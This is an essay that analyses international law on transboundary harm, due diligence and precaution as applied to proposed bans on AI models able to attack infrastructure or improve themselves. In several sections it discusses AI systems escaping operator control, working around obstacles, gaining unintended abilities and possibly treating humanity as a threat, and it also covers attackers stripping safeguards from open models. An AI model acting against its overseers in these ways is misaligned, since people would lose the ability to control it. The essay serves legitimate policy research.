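Several lawyers argue that the limit to physical harm applies only to the articles. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, maintain that the customary duty to prevent transboundary harm is "not limited to physical harms". They attribute the Commission's restriction to convenience, and the commentary supports them. The Commission wanted a "manageable scope" and did not claim that states have no duties to each other when harm arises in other ways. But leaving such harm out of the articles does not show that custom covers it. Showing that requires evidence of what states have done and accepted.

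Pemmaraju traces the phrase "physical consequences" to drafts from the 1980s, so states had time to object. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, reports that in 2000 the Netherlands acknowledged the wish to keep the articles manageable but doubted that the word "physical" was broad enough. The Commission kept the word. Kreuzer concludes that states found the limit too restrictive, but quotes only the Dutch comment.

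Kreuzer's better evidence comes from radio. A 1927 convention required states to operate their radio stations, as far as possible, without interfering with other countries' communications, and a 1995 survey by the Commission's own secretariat gave examples from broadcasting and airspace. Interference doesn't damage a ship's receiver, but it stops the operator from hearing the message, just as a power grid can be switched off while intact. The radio rules are therefore good evidence that loss of function can count as harm, but weaker evidence that harm can arrive by a non-physical route, because radio waves cross a border much as smoke does. Kreuzer also cites scholars who apply the duty to banking, tax and currency law. If they are right, customary law already covers some of the economic matters that the Commission set aside.

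The history of the duty also shows that it extends beyond pollution. McIntyre (2020), in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*, traces its practical beginnings to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when states had to take reasonable measures to protect foreigners on their territory, and foreigners' property, from private criminals. The Trail tribunal later applied the duty to fumes. This history does not help much with software, however, since robbery and assault are physical harms.

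A separate rule avoids this difficulty. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that such acts need not cause physical damage or reach any fixed threshold of harm. The rule applies only if the acts are contrary to another state's rights and the government knows of them or is in a position where it should know. If a government learns that a group in its capital is using an AI agent to attack a foreign power grid, it has to act. The rule is little use against a developer who only possesses a capable model, because possession does not infringe another state's rights.

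Human rights law has no clause about physical consequences either. The Inter-American Court's statement about damage abroad concerned environmental damage, but Druzin and colleagues extend it to any threat to life that originates in a state's territory, including one from AI development.

### The same argument over cyber operations

Specialists in cyber law have had to address this question because so much cyber harm occurs inside computers. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports its experts' agreement that transboundary harm need not involve physical damage to objects or injury to people. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, presents this view alongside the Commission's restriction. The experts' agreement is impressive as scholarship, but it does not create customary law.

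Some governments agree. According to Kreuzer, the Netherlands stated in 2019 that non-physical harm is relevant to the duty of prevention in cyberspace. In 2021 Germany accepted that substantial impairments of software might matter even without physical effects, although it was discussing violations of sovereignty, not the duty of prevention. Kreuzer admits that more such statements would be desirable but finds the exclusion of non-physical harm unconvincing, partly because it would leave the duty with little practical relevance in cyberspace. That argument may well persuade governments to accept the broader rule, but the rule's place in customary law will stay uncertain until more of them do.

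Other governments doubt whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace at all. Coco and de Souza Dias name Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as sceptics. A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed using information technology, but called this a voluntary norm. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) still lists the duty's legal status and its threshold of harm among the open questions.

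The Commission returned to the subject in 2025, when it added due diligence in general to its programme. Penelope Ridings, who leads the work, delivered a first report in 2026. In the debate that followed, Commission member Oyarzábal recalled in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) that several states had argued during the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond purely environmental harm. Oyarzábal also warned against treating environmental law as the template for every field, since some of its rules might carry over to general law only "through distortion". Both remarks bear on AI, because the Commission may eventually drop the physical limit but may also decide that parts of the environmental model do not transfer.

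If the broader view prevails, the power grid case becomes much easier. Kreuzer proposes asking whether an operation would have broken international law if a state had carried it out. If so, the harm is normally significant, even if a lone hacker caused it. Criminals who paralyse foreign hospitals with ransomware could meet this standard, and an AI agent that blacks out a country should meet it as well. The cyberattack ban would then target a harm that the duty of prevention covers. The broader view would help the self-improvement ban less, because its supporters would still have to identify a harm to people or property abroad.

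The broader view also affects AI development. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that the general duties of prevention already require states to take care in the design and development of AI, as well as in its use. Capability bans also apply at the development stage. But the measures Coco and Dias derive from these duties, such as testing and ongoing oversight, presuppose that development continues.

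Lawyers who reject the physical limit still disagree about propaganda. Coco and de Souza Dias list online disinformation, especially around elections, as a possible form of significant harm, and in their later work on AI they give the example of recommendation algorithms that spread it. Kreuzer is more doubtful that anyone can develop sufficiently clear legal criteria for harmful content. He raises this doubt when discussing Iran, which has argued that states must control technology companies under their jurisdiction or answer for violations of other states' "security and public order". A rule that treats foreign speech as transboundary harm would be at least as useful to censors as to election authorities.

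The broader view of harm doesn't change the result for the model that explains how to build a weapon. The harm there was already physical, and the case fails because a person has to decide to build the weapon and use it.

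## What if a person or an AI system stands between the developer and the damage?

Pollution is the simplest kind of transboundary harm because nothing between the chimney and the crops makes a choice. The wind carried sulphur dioxide from the Trail smelter to the farms. When the smelter cut its emissions on still mornings, less gas reached the farms, and the gas it held back did not reach them by another route. Scientists could also trace the gas to one plant, with one owner, in one country.

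Even in the Trail case, the tribunal had to decide where Canada's responsibility ended. It awarded compensation for damaged land but not for the trade that local businesses lost because their customers had become poorer. It called those losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) quotes this phrase to explain how lawyers limit responsibility for a chain of consequences.

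With AI, the chain from developer to damage often includes a person's decision or the system's own behaviour. In misuse, a person decides to do harm with a model that someone else developed. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. The cyberattack ban is mostly about misuse, and the self-improvement ban is mostly about loss of control. Misuse involves a wrongdoer who can face legal action but can also change plans when precautions get in the way, while loss of control may involve no wrongdoer.

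### Duties to stop other people's wrongdoing

International law has long held states responsible for failing to restrain private wrongdoers. The closest precedent to a rule about development is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. Britain was neutral in the American Civil War, but a British shipyard built a steamer for the Confederacy. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but the ship sailed in July 1862, before the order to stop it arrived. It took on guns in the Azores and, as the *Alabama*, captured or burned more than 60 merchant ships. The arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships.

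The treaty that set up the arbitration required a neutral government to use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out, in its territory, a ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" would make war on a friendly state. The arbitrators held that the required care rose in exact proportion to the risk that a lapse would create. They rejected Britain's argument that its own law had not given it enough power to intervene. A government that excused its inaction by citing a lack of AI legislation could expect the same answer. But the arbitrators also rejected the United States' claim that Britain should pay for prolonging the war.

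The case resembles a capability ban in that Britain's duty to stop the *Alabama* arose before the ship was armed or anyone had done harm with it. But the duty depended on what the buyers meant to do, and British yards remained free to build fast steamers for other customers. A developer training a general-purpose model has no single customer whose plans the government could discover, and most of the eventual users will have lawful purposes. The arbitration is therefore good authority for stopping a company that builds an attack model for a known criminal group, but much weaker authority for forbidding everyone to develop a model with that ability.

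The *Corfu Channel* rule against knowingly letting others misuse a state's territory also applies in peacetime. The case is most useful for AI because of how the International Court of Justice dealt with missing evidence. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the Albanians had kept a close watch on that coast and must have known about the minelaying, yet had not warned the approaching ships. The judges let Britain prove this knowledge with circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the place where direct proof would have been, but they did not presume it just because the mines lay in Albanian waters.

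Governments do not usually monitor what runs in data centres. A model preparing an attack on rented computers may look much like any other customer's work, so a state could plausibly deny that it knew. Coco and Dias limit this defence by relying on what a state should have known. It is well documented that AI systems can fail in situations they were not trained for, so in their view a state should expect harm from such uses. Their example is a company in one state that uses facial recognition on ethnic groups in another state, although the system has not learned to recognise them.

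That reasoning fits malfunctions better than misuse, where the system does what its user wants. But a similar argument could be made about misuse if a developer's own tests show that a model can break into the controls of a power grid. A government that has seen the results can hardly claim that an attempt was unforeseeable. The law on new weapons suggests a limit to this argument. Coco and Dias explain that a state reviewing a weapon has to assess its normal or expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse.

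A state can also meet these duties and still fail to prevent harm. On Coco and Dias's account, a state must acquire the minimum governmental machinery to restrain wrongdoers, but after that it only has to behave reasonably. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, adds that a state that has exercised due diligence is not responsible even for the malicious acts of rogue actors. It must still notify the states likely to suffer, but Chesterman concedes that this may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. The *Corfu Channel* rule also still does not apply to a model that nobody has misused.

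A supporter of the cyberattack ban could answer that if reasonable policing cannot stop misuse, reasonable care requires that the tool not be built. That is a serious argument for a new rule, but none of these authorities imposes that requirement.

### Does the wrongdoer's choice break the chain?

When someone misuses a developer's model, the developer will blame that person. Buchan's article on the use of force deals with a similar defence. It concerns states that deploy their own AI systems, so it does not directly apply to private developers, but its account of causation is useful in their case too.

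Lawyers usually ask two questions about cause: whether the harm would in fact have happened without the conduct, and whether it is too remote for the law to hold someone responsible. International courts have variously required a direct link, a proximate one or a foreseeable result. Buchan favours reasonable foreseeability, which Australia, New Zealand and the African Union have used in statements on cyber operations. Requiring a direct link would exclude too many indirect effects, and proximity is vague.

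Under Buchan's test, a state's responsibility for harm caused by someone else's malicious act depends largely on how predictable the act was. Suppose a hacker reprograms a state's AI system to attack civilians. The state remains responsible if it should have known that someone could hack the system in this way. If the system was secure and had been rigorously tested, the hacker's intervention counts as a new and independent cause, and the state is not responsible.

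This reasoning weakens a private developer's excuse that someone else caused the damage, at least once a form of misuse is well known. The state's responsibility would still rest on its own lack of diligence, because a company's model is not an instrument of the state. The test also does not clearly support a ban. A developer could make misuse less foreseeable by testing and securing a model, but the cyberattack ban would prohibit developing the model however well the developer protected it.

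### Opponents who adapt

Misuse is easier to foresee than to prevent because attackers, unlike smoke, can respond to whatever a government does. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) examines what happens when governments take a precautionary approach to opponents of this kind. The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 called for attacks on potential enemies before their threat was imminent, even if their capacities and intentions were uncertain. It also shifted the burden of proof, requiring "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction. This reasoning led to a war in Iraq, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

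Stern and Wiener accept that governments should consider the worst case, but warn that acting on it alone can create unforeseen dangers. They recommend assessing "the full portfolio of risks", including those a measure increases as well as those it reduces. American regulators already had a procedure for reviewing health and environmental precautions this way, but there was none for counterterrorism.

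For the cyberattack ban, such an assessment would have to include the attackers' likely responses. They could use a model from a country without the ban, or a copy from before the ban took effect. They could also do some of the work themselves. The ban covers only models that can break into infrastructure without human help, so developers could still lawfully build one that needs a little help, and a skilled criminal using it might do almost as much damage. Developers can also move their training to another country, which affects the self-improvement ban just as much.

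Adaptation is also the best reason to prefer a capability ban to a use ban. Criminals already ignore laws against breaking into power grids, so a law against using AI to do it would add little. Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are more useful, but an attacker can keep trying until one request gets through. A capability ban would leave attackers without a model to misuse, provided nobody developed one anyway.

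This advantage depends on how many countries adopt the ban. Limiting sulphur at one smelter reduced the damage in the valley below it, whatever smelters elsewhere were doing. A ban in one country may prevent few attacks if equally capable models remain available from other countries. Anyone making a precautionary case for the ban therefore has to show that the capability is dangerous and also give some reason to think that enough developers would comply to make attacks rarer or less severe.

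### When the AI system itself causes the harm

If people lose control of an AI system, it can cause damage without any third party having decided to do wrong. One could compare the system to a dangerous substance that has escaped or to an independent wrongdoer.

The comparison with a wrongdoer has some factual support, because an AI system that pursues a goal may work around an obstacle, as a burglar would, whereas a chemical stays in its tank unless the tank fails. But the law on wrongdoers assumes someone whom a state can warn, arrest or sue, and an AI system cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence. It is also unclear whether something that no person intended is an "act" under the *Corfu Channel* rule.

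Treating the AI system as a hazardous thing avoids these problems, because the people who made and kept it remain responsible even when it acts on its own. English law, for example, has traditionally held the keeper of an escaped tiger liable for the injuries it causes. The comparison is imperfect because engineers know fairly well what will contain a chemical or a tiger, but less about what will contain an AI system. Coco and Dias stress that AI systems are unpredictable when they face new tasks or surroundings, and argue that states cannot use this unpredictability as an excuse because they already know about it.

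On balance, the AI system is legally closer to a hazardous substance, although anyone designing its containment would do better to treat it like a burglar. This gives some support to the self-improvement ban but doesn't settle the matter, because states normally require safe handling of hazardous substances and prohibit them outright only in some cases. A supporter of the ban would have to argue that no available containment is good enough for a model that can improve itself, which is as much an engineering claim as a legal one.

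The result also depends on who runs the system. Chesterman explains that the conduct of an AI system used by a government agency counts as the state's own, even if the system goes beyond its intended limits. If a private company's system does the same thing, the state is responsible only for failing to guard against the harm.

For a government's own systems, scholars also dispute whether intention matters. Most who have considered the question think that a state breaks the prohibition on the use of force only if it meant to use force. Buchan disagrees, largely because of what states have said after mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew had outdated maps, and China called this a blatant breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since Buchan admits that China did not specifically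 cite the prohibition on force. More recent statements on cyber operations support Buchan somewhat better, because none of them makes intention a condition, though many require that the operation cause the damage.

Buchan considers software that a state has programmed only to copy data from a foreign network, but that starts deleting data or shutting the network down. He would hold the state responsible if it deployed the software without being reasonably confident of what it would do. This case is closer to the fear behind the self-improvement ban than anything in the law on private wrongdoers, because the software acquires an ability that its developer did not give it. But Buchan would only bar states from deploying such a system until its behaviour is predictable enough, which would not prevent anyone from developing one.

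### A disaster without a culprit

Under human rights law, a state's duty to protect life doesn't depend on there being a wrongdoer, because it also covers natural dangers. The leading case is *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), in the European Court of Human Rights, about mudslides in Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people near Mount Elbrus. Two rivers there were known to cause mudslides, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and in July 2000 a series of them killed eight people.

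In *Budayeva and Others v Russia*, nobody had caused the mudslides, but the authorities had received warnings. An earlier slide had damaged the dam meant to hold back the mud, and the authorities had neither repaired it nor set up observation posts to alert residents. The court found that Russia had violated the right to life. According to a case note on the judgment, the risk was foreseeable and life-threatening, and the state had not done enough despite having a broad choice of measures.

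Druzin and colleagues rely on this judgment to extend the duty to AI at the design stage, and even to a "rogue AI system" that people can no longer control. The inference is sound, though limited. A state that must protect people from mudslides can hardly refuse to protect them from software just because software is not a person.

The harder question is what the state must know. Stoyanova, in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, confirms that the court generally asks what the authorities knew or ought to have known, as it did in *Osman*. The authorities in Tyrnauz knew which rivers were dangerous and what needed repair, so *Budayeva* widens the range of causes that can trigger the duty without lowering the standard of knowledge. It would help the victims of a model that had already shown dangerous behaviour in tests, but it gives little guidance on a loss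 of control that experts only suspect could happen.

Another part of the court's case law is more helpful to the bans. In *Kolyadenko And Others v Russia*, a 2012 case about flooding below a reservoir, the court said that the extent of the state's duty depends on where the threat comes from and how far anyone can reduce it. A ban cannot prevent a mudslide, so the state's duty in Tyrnauz was to repair, monitor and warn. AI models exist only because people develop them, so a government can intervene at the source. This argument applies equally to both bans, but strict supervision would also intervene at the source.

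The protection is narrower for property. In *Budayeva* the applicants complained about the destruction of their homes and belongings, but the court found no violation of the right to property. If a runaway AI system cut off a city's electricity, the families of patients who died could rely on the judgment with more confidence than a restaurant owner whose food had spoiled.

### One attack through five states

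The Trail tribunal easily identified the state of origin, the International Law Commission's term for the state where someone plans or carries out a dangerous activity. An AI attack could have several states of origin. Suppose a company in state A publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. A group in state B removes the model's safeguards and trains it further to attack industrial controls. Someone in state D then rents servers in state C, runs the altered model on them and shuts down the power grid in state E.

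| State | What happens there | Why it might be a state of origin | Evidence that E would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A company trains and publishes the model | The government could have regulated the training and the release | Test results from before publication, and records of what the government knew |
| B | A group alters the model | The group made the model more dangerous there | A copy of the altered model to compare with the original, and proof of where the group worked |
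| C | A hosting company rents out servers | The attacking software runs there | Server logs, and a date by which the government knew or should have known |
| D | A customer launches the attack | The person who decided to do harm is there | Login and payment records that identify the customer and the place |
| E | The power fails | It is the injured state, not a state of origin | Records from the grid that show how the intruder got in |

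State D has the clearest duty, because someone there has chosen to attack another country. It may also be the hardest to identify if the customer used a false name and a stolen payment card. Sayapin observes in *International Law for a Fragile World*, a blog post of April 2026, that technical attribution of a cyber operation can take months, and governments may still disagree about who was responsible.

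State C is easier to find but probably less to blame, because a hosting company there may know only that a customer is using a lot of computing power. Once E tells C's government about the attack, C can no longer claim ignorance, and under the *Corfu Channel* rule it must do what it reasonably can to stop the attack. This could end the blackout sooner, but it would not identify the attacker. If B's group worked anonymously, E might have to reconstruct the group's role from the altered model, which it could do only after obtaining a copy.

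The case against A matters most for a capability ban because the developer built the model there. A's government could argue that it did not cause the blackout, since the attacker would have used another model if this one had not existed. That is a good defence under the usual test of factual causation, if it is true. Buchan describes an alternative test, under which conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions sufficient to produce the harm. A's model would probably meet it because the attacker used that model, but international courts have rarely if ever adopted the test. A's position is weaker on remoteness, since anyone who publishes a model's parameters can foresee that others will alter them.

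The law is unsettled even when nobody in the chain is a criminal. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American open model, gives patients inaccurate information. The local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is not. The five-state case is harder still because the people in B and D are hiding.

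### Could the law choose one responsible party?

Nuclear law avoids much of this tracing by deciding in advance who pays. As Tran explains, the international conventions channel liability to the reactor operator, without proof of fault. Victims know whom to claim against, and the operator must have insurance. Under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from the operator's cover, followed by at least €500 million from the state where the plant is and €300 million from the member states together. The operator is liable even after a terrorist attack, so victims can still be compensated when a third party causes the damage deliberately.

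A similar rule for the five-state attack would probably make A's company pay, because it is the only participant E can identify that is also likely to have enough money. Tran doubts that such a rule could work generally. Reactors are large, fixed installations whose operators can afford insurance and control the risk. AI companies range from very large firms to start-ups, and many may contribute to one system in ways nobody can separate afterwards. Tran describes choosing the right party in such a fragmented industry as close to infeasible.

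Chesterman suggests making attribution easier instead, through a global rule that an AI system's conduct must always be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. In the example, this would link the servers in C to a known company or person. The rule would be hard to apply to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can try to remove whatever identifies their source. A strict version might prevent developers from publishing open-weight models.

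Sayapin argues that the problem is more basic, because international law depends on identifying actors whose decisions can be judged, while harm from AI may come from many systems interacting, with no single decision behind it. When trading programs crash financial markets within minutes, it may be clear which institutions ran them but not who caused the crash. Sayapin calls for due diligence to become a continuous duty to assess and reduce such risks in advance.

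This describes some accidents well, and it could fit a loss of control involving several companies' systems. It fits the five-state attack less well, because a person in D decided to black out E, and E's difficulty is finding that person and proving the connection. Sayapin's proposal is also explicitly a reform, so it is not evidence that states already have the duty it describes.

### Looking forward and looking back

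Supporters of precaution have a strong reply to all these problems of attribution. A precautionary measure is meant to prevent future harm, so a government can restrict an activity without proving who caused an earlier disaster, or even that one occurred. As at Trail, A's government could act on suspicion and regulate the company that is about to train the model. It would not have to predict which group in B will alter the model or which customer in D will use it.

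The difficulty of tracing harm afterwards may even be a reason to act earlier. If E will probably never identify its attacker, the threat of punishment will deter few attackers and E may receive no compensation, so prevention is worth more.

The reply means that a government need not prove who caused the harm, but it must still have reason to think that the capability could lead to the harm and that restricting it would help. Attackers' ability to switch to other models therefore matters when a government is considering a ban, as well as after an attack.

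Enforcing the ban raises the problem of attribution again. Suppose investigators search a server in C and find a model that can improve itself significantly without approval. If the model already had this ability when A's company published it, the company broke the self-improvement ban. If the group in B added the ability, the group did, because altering a model in this way is also development. To decide which, the investigators need to know where the model came from and what it could do at each stage. If the model has rewritten parts of itself, they may also have to work out which changes people made and which it made on its own.

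Between states, the problem is getting evidence of a violation and having the power to act on it. If the ban were in a treaty, E would have to show which government had failed to enforce it before demanding compensation. If E retaliated against the wrong state, it would itself be breaking international law. Chesterman considers enforcing compliance the biggest hurdle for international law in this field, and a ban on development would face it too. A government could deny that a secret training programme existed, and other states would have to find the programme and establish who was running it before anyone had used the model.

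## How does precaution choose when the same capability both protects and harms?

A government that bans a dangerous capability also takes it away from people who would have used it for protection. The Trail smelter produced useful metal, but its fumes protected nobody, so limiting them made nobody less safe. But a model that can break into a power grid can also show the grid's owner which weaknesses to repair. Serious damage could follow whether a government bans such a model or allows it, so a general instruction to guard against serious damage doesn't settle whether to ban it.

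### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turns this difficulty into a general objection to precaution. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) considers a strong version of the principle, which requires the state to regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The threshold for plausibility is low, and above it there is a presumption in favour of strict controls. Sunstein objects that this principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

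The objection is that the strong principle can contradict itself. It forbids an activity that might cause serious harm, but if stopping the activity might also cause serious harm, it forbids stopping too, so neither choice is permitted. Sunstein writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

Regulation can cause harm by depriving people of something that would have protected them. Strict testing keeps unsafe medicines off the market, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a worse substitute. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency feared that strict limits on arsenic in tap water would drive people to private wells that contained even more.

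Sunstein's objection does not refute weak versions of the principle, such as the second sentence of Principle 15, which he accepts. But weak versions don't support a ban in particular, because they remove an excuse for delaying either a ban on a capability or its development for defence. Trouwborst's stronger reading requires states to act against serious or irreversible threats, so Sunstein's objection applies whenever a measure against one such threat worsens another.

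Sunstein also explains that the strong principle seems to give clear advice because people tend to look at only some of the risks. They worry more about losing what they have than about missing a benefit, and more about new dangers than familiar ones. An AI system that attacks hospitals is a new and vivid danger, so a ban looks like the cautious choice to people who overlook the familiar danger of flaws already in the hospitals' software.

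### Finding flaws in software

Pollutants sometimes raise the same problem. Sunstein's example is ground-level ozone, which damages people's health but may also protect them from skin cancer and cataracts. More often, limiting a pollutant costs money, and the law can rank safety above money, as the EU court did in *Artegodan*. That ranking doesn't help with the cyberattack ban, where safety is at stake on both sides because the capability might cause a blackout or prevent one.

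Pollution is also easier to separate from the useful activity, as the controls on the Trail smelter showed. By contrast, someone looking for a flaw to repair does much the same work as someone looking for a flaw to exploit, until the last steps.

Attackers exploit only a small share of publicly known software flaws. If AI multiplies the number of flaws discovered and that share stays the same, attackers will exploit more flaws in total. But most of these flaws are already in the software, and attackers might find some of them without AI.

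How much defenders gain from finding flaws depends on whether fixes keep up with reports. A report protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and a program's maintainers may receive reports faster than they can handle them.

The capability protects people best when it finds a flaw before anyone uses the product. Suppose a government is about to adopt a new standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. If an AI model finds a serious weakness in the proposed method, the designers can withdraw the method, and no systems in use need repair.

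If the method becomes a standard before anyone discovers its weakness, an attacker who later finds the weakness can exploit it in every system that relies on the method. The benefit of the capability therefore depends on who uses it first and when.

The cyberattack ban would still allow a model that can find flaws but cannot carry out a whole intrusion without human help. The protection lost under the ban would therefore depend on whether developers can build that model without also building the prohibited one, and on whether regulators can tell the two apart.

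### An invented example

A simple calculation shows what a government would need to know. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a country has a 2% chance each year of suffering a crippling cyberattack. A new AI capability would raise this risk by 3 percentage points if attackers had it and lower it by 2 if defenders had it. Without a ban, both sides have it, and the yearly risk is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3%.

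If the government bans the capability, defenders obey and lose their 2 points of protection. Attackers may still get it, perhaps from a country without a ban. If the probability that they get it is q, the yearly risk with the ban is 2 + 3q per cent. The ban makes the country safer only if 2 + 3q is less than 3, which means q is below one third.

| Chance that attackers evade the ban (q) | Yearly risk with the ban | Yearly risk without it |
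|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 3% |
| One third | 3% | 3% |
| 60% | 3.8% | 3% |
| 100% | 5% | 3% |

More generally, if the capability adds *a* points in attackers' hands and removes *d* in defenders' hands, the ban helps only if q is less than 1 − *d*/*a*. If repairs are so slow that defenders remove only half a point instead of 2, the ban helps as long as q is below five sixths. If defenders remove 3 points, because they usually find flaws before anyone deploys the software, the ban cannot help. Evidence of a long repair backlog would therefore strengthen the case for the cyberattack ban, and evidence that defenders find most flaws before deployment would weaken it.

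A government will not know q exactly, but it may not need to. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) describes breakeven analysis, a method for deciding when only a range is known. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the invented example, a government can adopt the ban if it is sure q is below 20%, and should not if it is sure q is above 50%. If q could be anywhere between 10% and 70%, the method can't settle the choice. Attackers' ability to adapt is a reason to expect a high q, and a court reviewing the ban for proportionality would probably ask about this ability too.

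The precautionary principle doesn't supply any of these numbers. Officials are uncertain about both the protection a ban would remove and the attacks it would prevent.

### Choosing by the worst case

When probabilities are unknown, decision-makers can use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule resembles strong precaution and seems to avoid the need for numbers.

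In the invented example, the maximin rule gives no answer because the worst outcome, a crippling attack, could happen with or without the ban. The ban may make the attack more or less likely, but the rule takes no account of likelihood.

A supporter of the rule could instead compare the highest *risk* under each option. With the ban, the highest risk is 5%, which occurs if attackers are certain to evade the ban. Without the ban it is 3%, so the rule would now recommend allowing the capability. But the risk is 3% only if defenders make good use of the capability. If they might never install the repairs, the risk without a ban could also reach 5%, and the two options would tie again.

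The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower use of the maximin rule in a 2006 article, which Sunstein discusses at length. Suppose that option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely any of these outcomes is, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner takes three conditions for reasoning in this way from the political philosopher John Rawls:

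1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other option could have an outcome that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcome must be realistic. This version of precaution is much more precise than the strong principle Sunstein attacks, but it may not cover everything people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few cautious practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle does.

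The cyberattack ban fails the second condition. A crippling attack remains possible under the ban, so the ban does not guarantee a safe minimum. The government also gives up protection against that same attack, and this protection is not a luxury like the extra $50.

### Does extinction break the tie?

The self-improvement ban is a better candidate for worst-case reasoning, because the feared outcome is much worse than anything that seems likely to result from the ban. Druzin and colleagues rely on this difference. They argue that states must act because the possible harm is so great, even though most of the experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable.

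Sunstein's own work offers some support for precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown. For irreversible harm, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends buying an "option", which means paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

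In 2024 Sunstein applied this thinking to AI. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and it would be unwise to wait for more information, even if some of the measures turn out to have been unnecessary. Sunstein made the best argument against strong precaution, yet he makes an exception for the kind of danger that the self-improvement ban addresses. The exception is limited, because choosing by the worst case makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and caution does not sacrifice anything very large. Sunstein also points out that Gardiner's example of genetically modified crops now looks badly out of date, which is a reason not to apply the method too confidently.

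The condition about unknown probabilities fits the self-improvement ban well. In a 2025 exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out four ways in which humanity might survive the development of AI:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
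- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

If each of these has an even chance of working after the earlier ones fail, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how easily the 6.25% figure changes. Some methods of oversight depend on AI systems having acceptable goals, or on a successful ban, so they will not be available if those have already failed. Accounting for this raises the figure to about 10.4%. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one with an even chance of success lowers the original 6.25% to about 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to about 0.4%. Since nobody can count these unknown possibilities, Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible number, or even range, for the chance of disaster.

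Extinction plainly meets the condition that the outcome be unacceptable. Whether self-improvement could realistically lead to extinction is more open to dispute, though Cappelen and colleagues note that researchers are already working toward AI systems that improve AI.

The second of Gardiner's conditions is the hardest for the ban to satisfy. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A supporter of the ban could reasonably answer that it targets only one ability and leaves all less capable models alone, and that people could live well with those. But Gardiner's condition refers to a minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and a ban that some developers evade can't guarantee one, because extinction would still be possible.

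McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, expects AI to warn of dangers from other new technologies, such as biotechnology and nanotechnology. If a ban delayed a warning about an extinction risk, extinction could again follow from either banning the capability or allowing it. This example only partly fits the self-improvement ban, because a system that analyses data and gives warnings does not need to be able to improve itself without approval. The ban might slow the system's development but would not prohibit it.

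The size of the danger justifies large economic sacrifices, because lost income is not comparable to extinction, but it doesn't show that a ban would make extinction less likely.

### What happens if a ban fails?

Grossi describes how a failed ban could make matters worse. In this scenario, governments ban further development after an AI accident, and research funding disappears. Somebody builds a powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself. Because other researchers have stopped working on such systems, their control methods are out of date when the new system appears.

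Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents arguably held back research into safer reactors and left the world relying on older ones. Grossi also suggests that a powerful AI system might see humanity as a threat after learning that people had tried to prevent its existence. The point about outdated methods is more convincing. A government could reduce that problem by continuing to fund research on control, although some of that research might need the models that the ban prohibits.

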